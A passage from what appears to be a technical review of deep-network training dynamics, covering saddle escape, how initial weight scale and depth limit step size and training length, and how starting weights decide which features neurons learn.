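|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 4 | 9 | Both |
| 3 | 0.01 | 98 | 197 | Only the stronger |
| 3 | 0.02 | 48 | 97 | Both |

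In all three cases, gradient flow from almost every starting point with positive products eventually learns both features. Whether the network has learned the weaker one when training stops depends on its depth and on a factor-of-two difference in its initial weights.

*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* proves that in a network with a single output, all the features of the target leave the first saddle together. They grow in proportions that the target and the input distribution fix in advance. A feature can therefore be weak in the trained network because its share is small, even if the network escaped the saddle on time.

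In the sweeps of Atanasov and colleagues, the number of training steps limits how large D can be. In a network with L layers, the largest stable step size grows like D^(2/L), while the smallest that completes the escape in T steps is about D/T. Training can therefore succeed only if T is at least about D^(1−2/L). If initial weights of scale ε correspond to D = ε^(−L), this minimum is ε^(−(L−2)), the same power law as for escape from the origin of a deep network. For L = 6 and D = 10⁶, the minimum is about 10,000 steps, ignoring constants. In long enough runs, networks with large D matched or beat those with D = 1. In shorter runs, accuracy fell again at large D.

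The starting weights can also determine which of several equally good features a neuron learns. In the group-composition task, He and colleagues prove that when the order of the elements does not matter, the representation that dominates a neuron at the start almost surely stays dominant, and the others shrink exponentially. Under a uniformly random start, every non-trivial representation is equally likely to dominate, so the same neuron can learn different features in two successful training runs.
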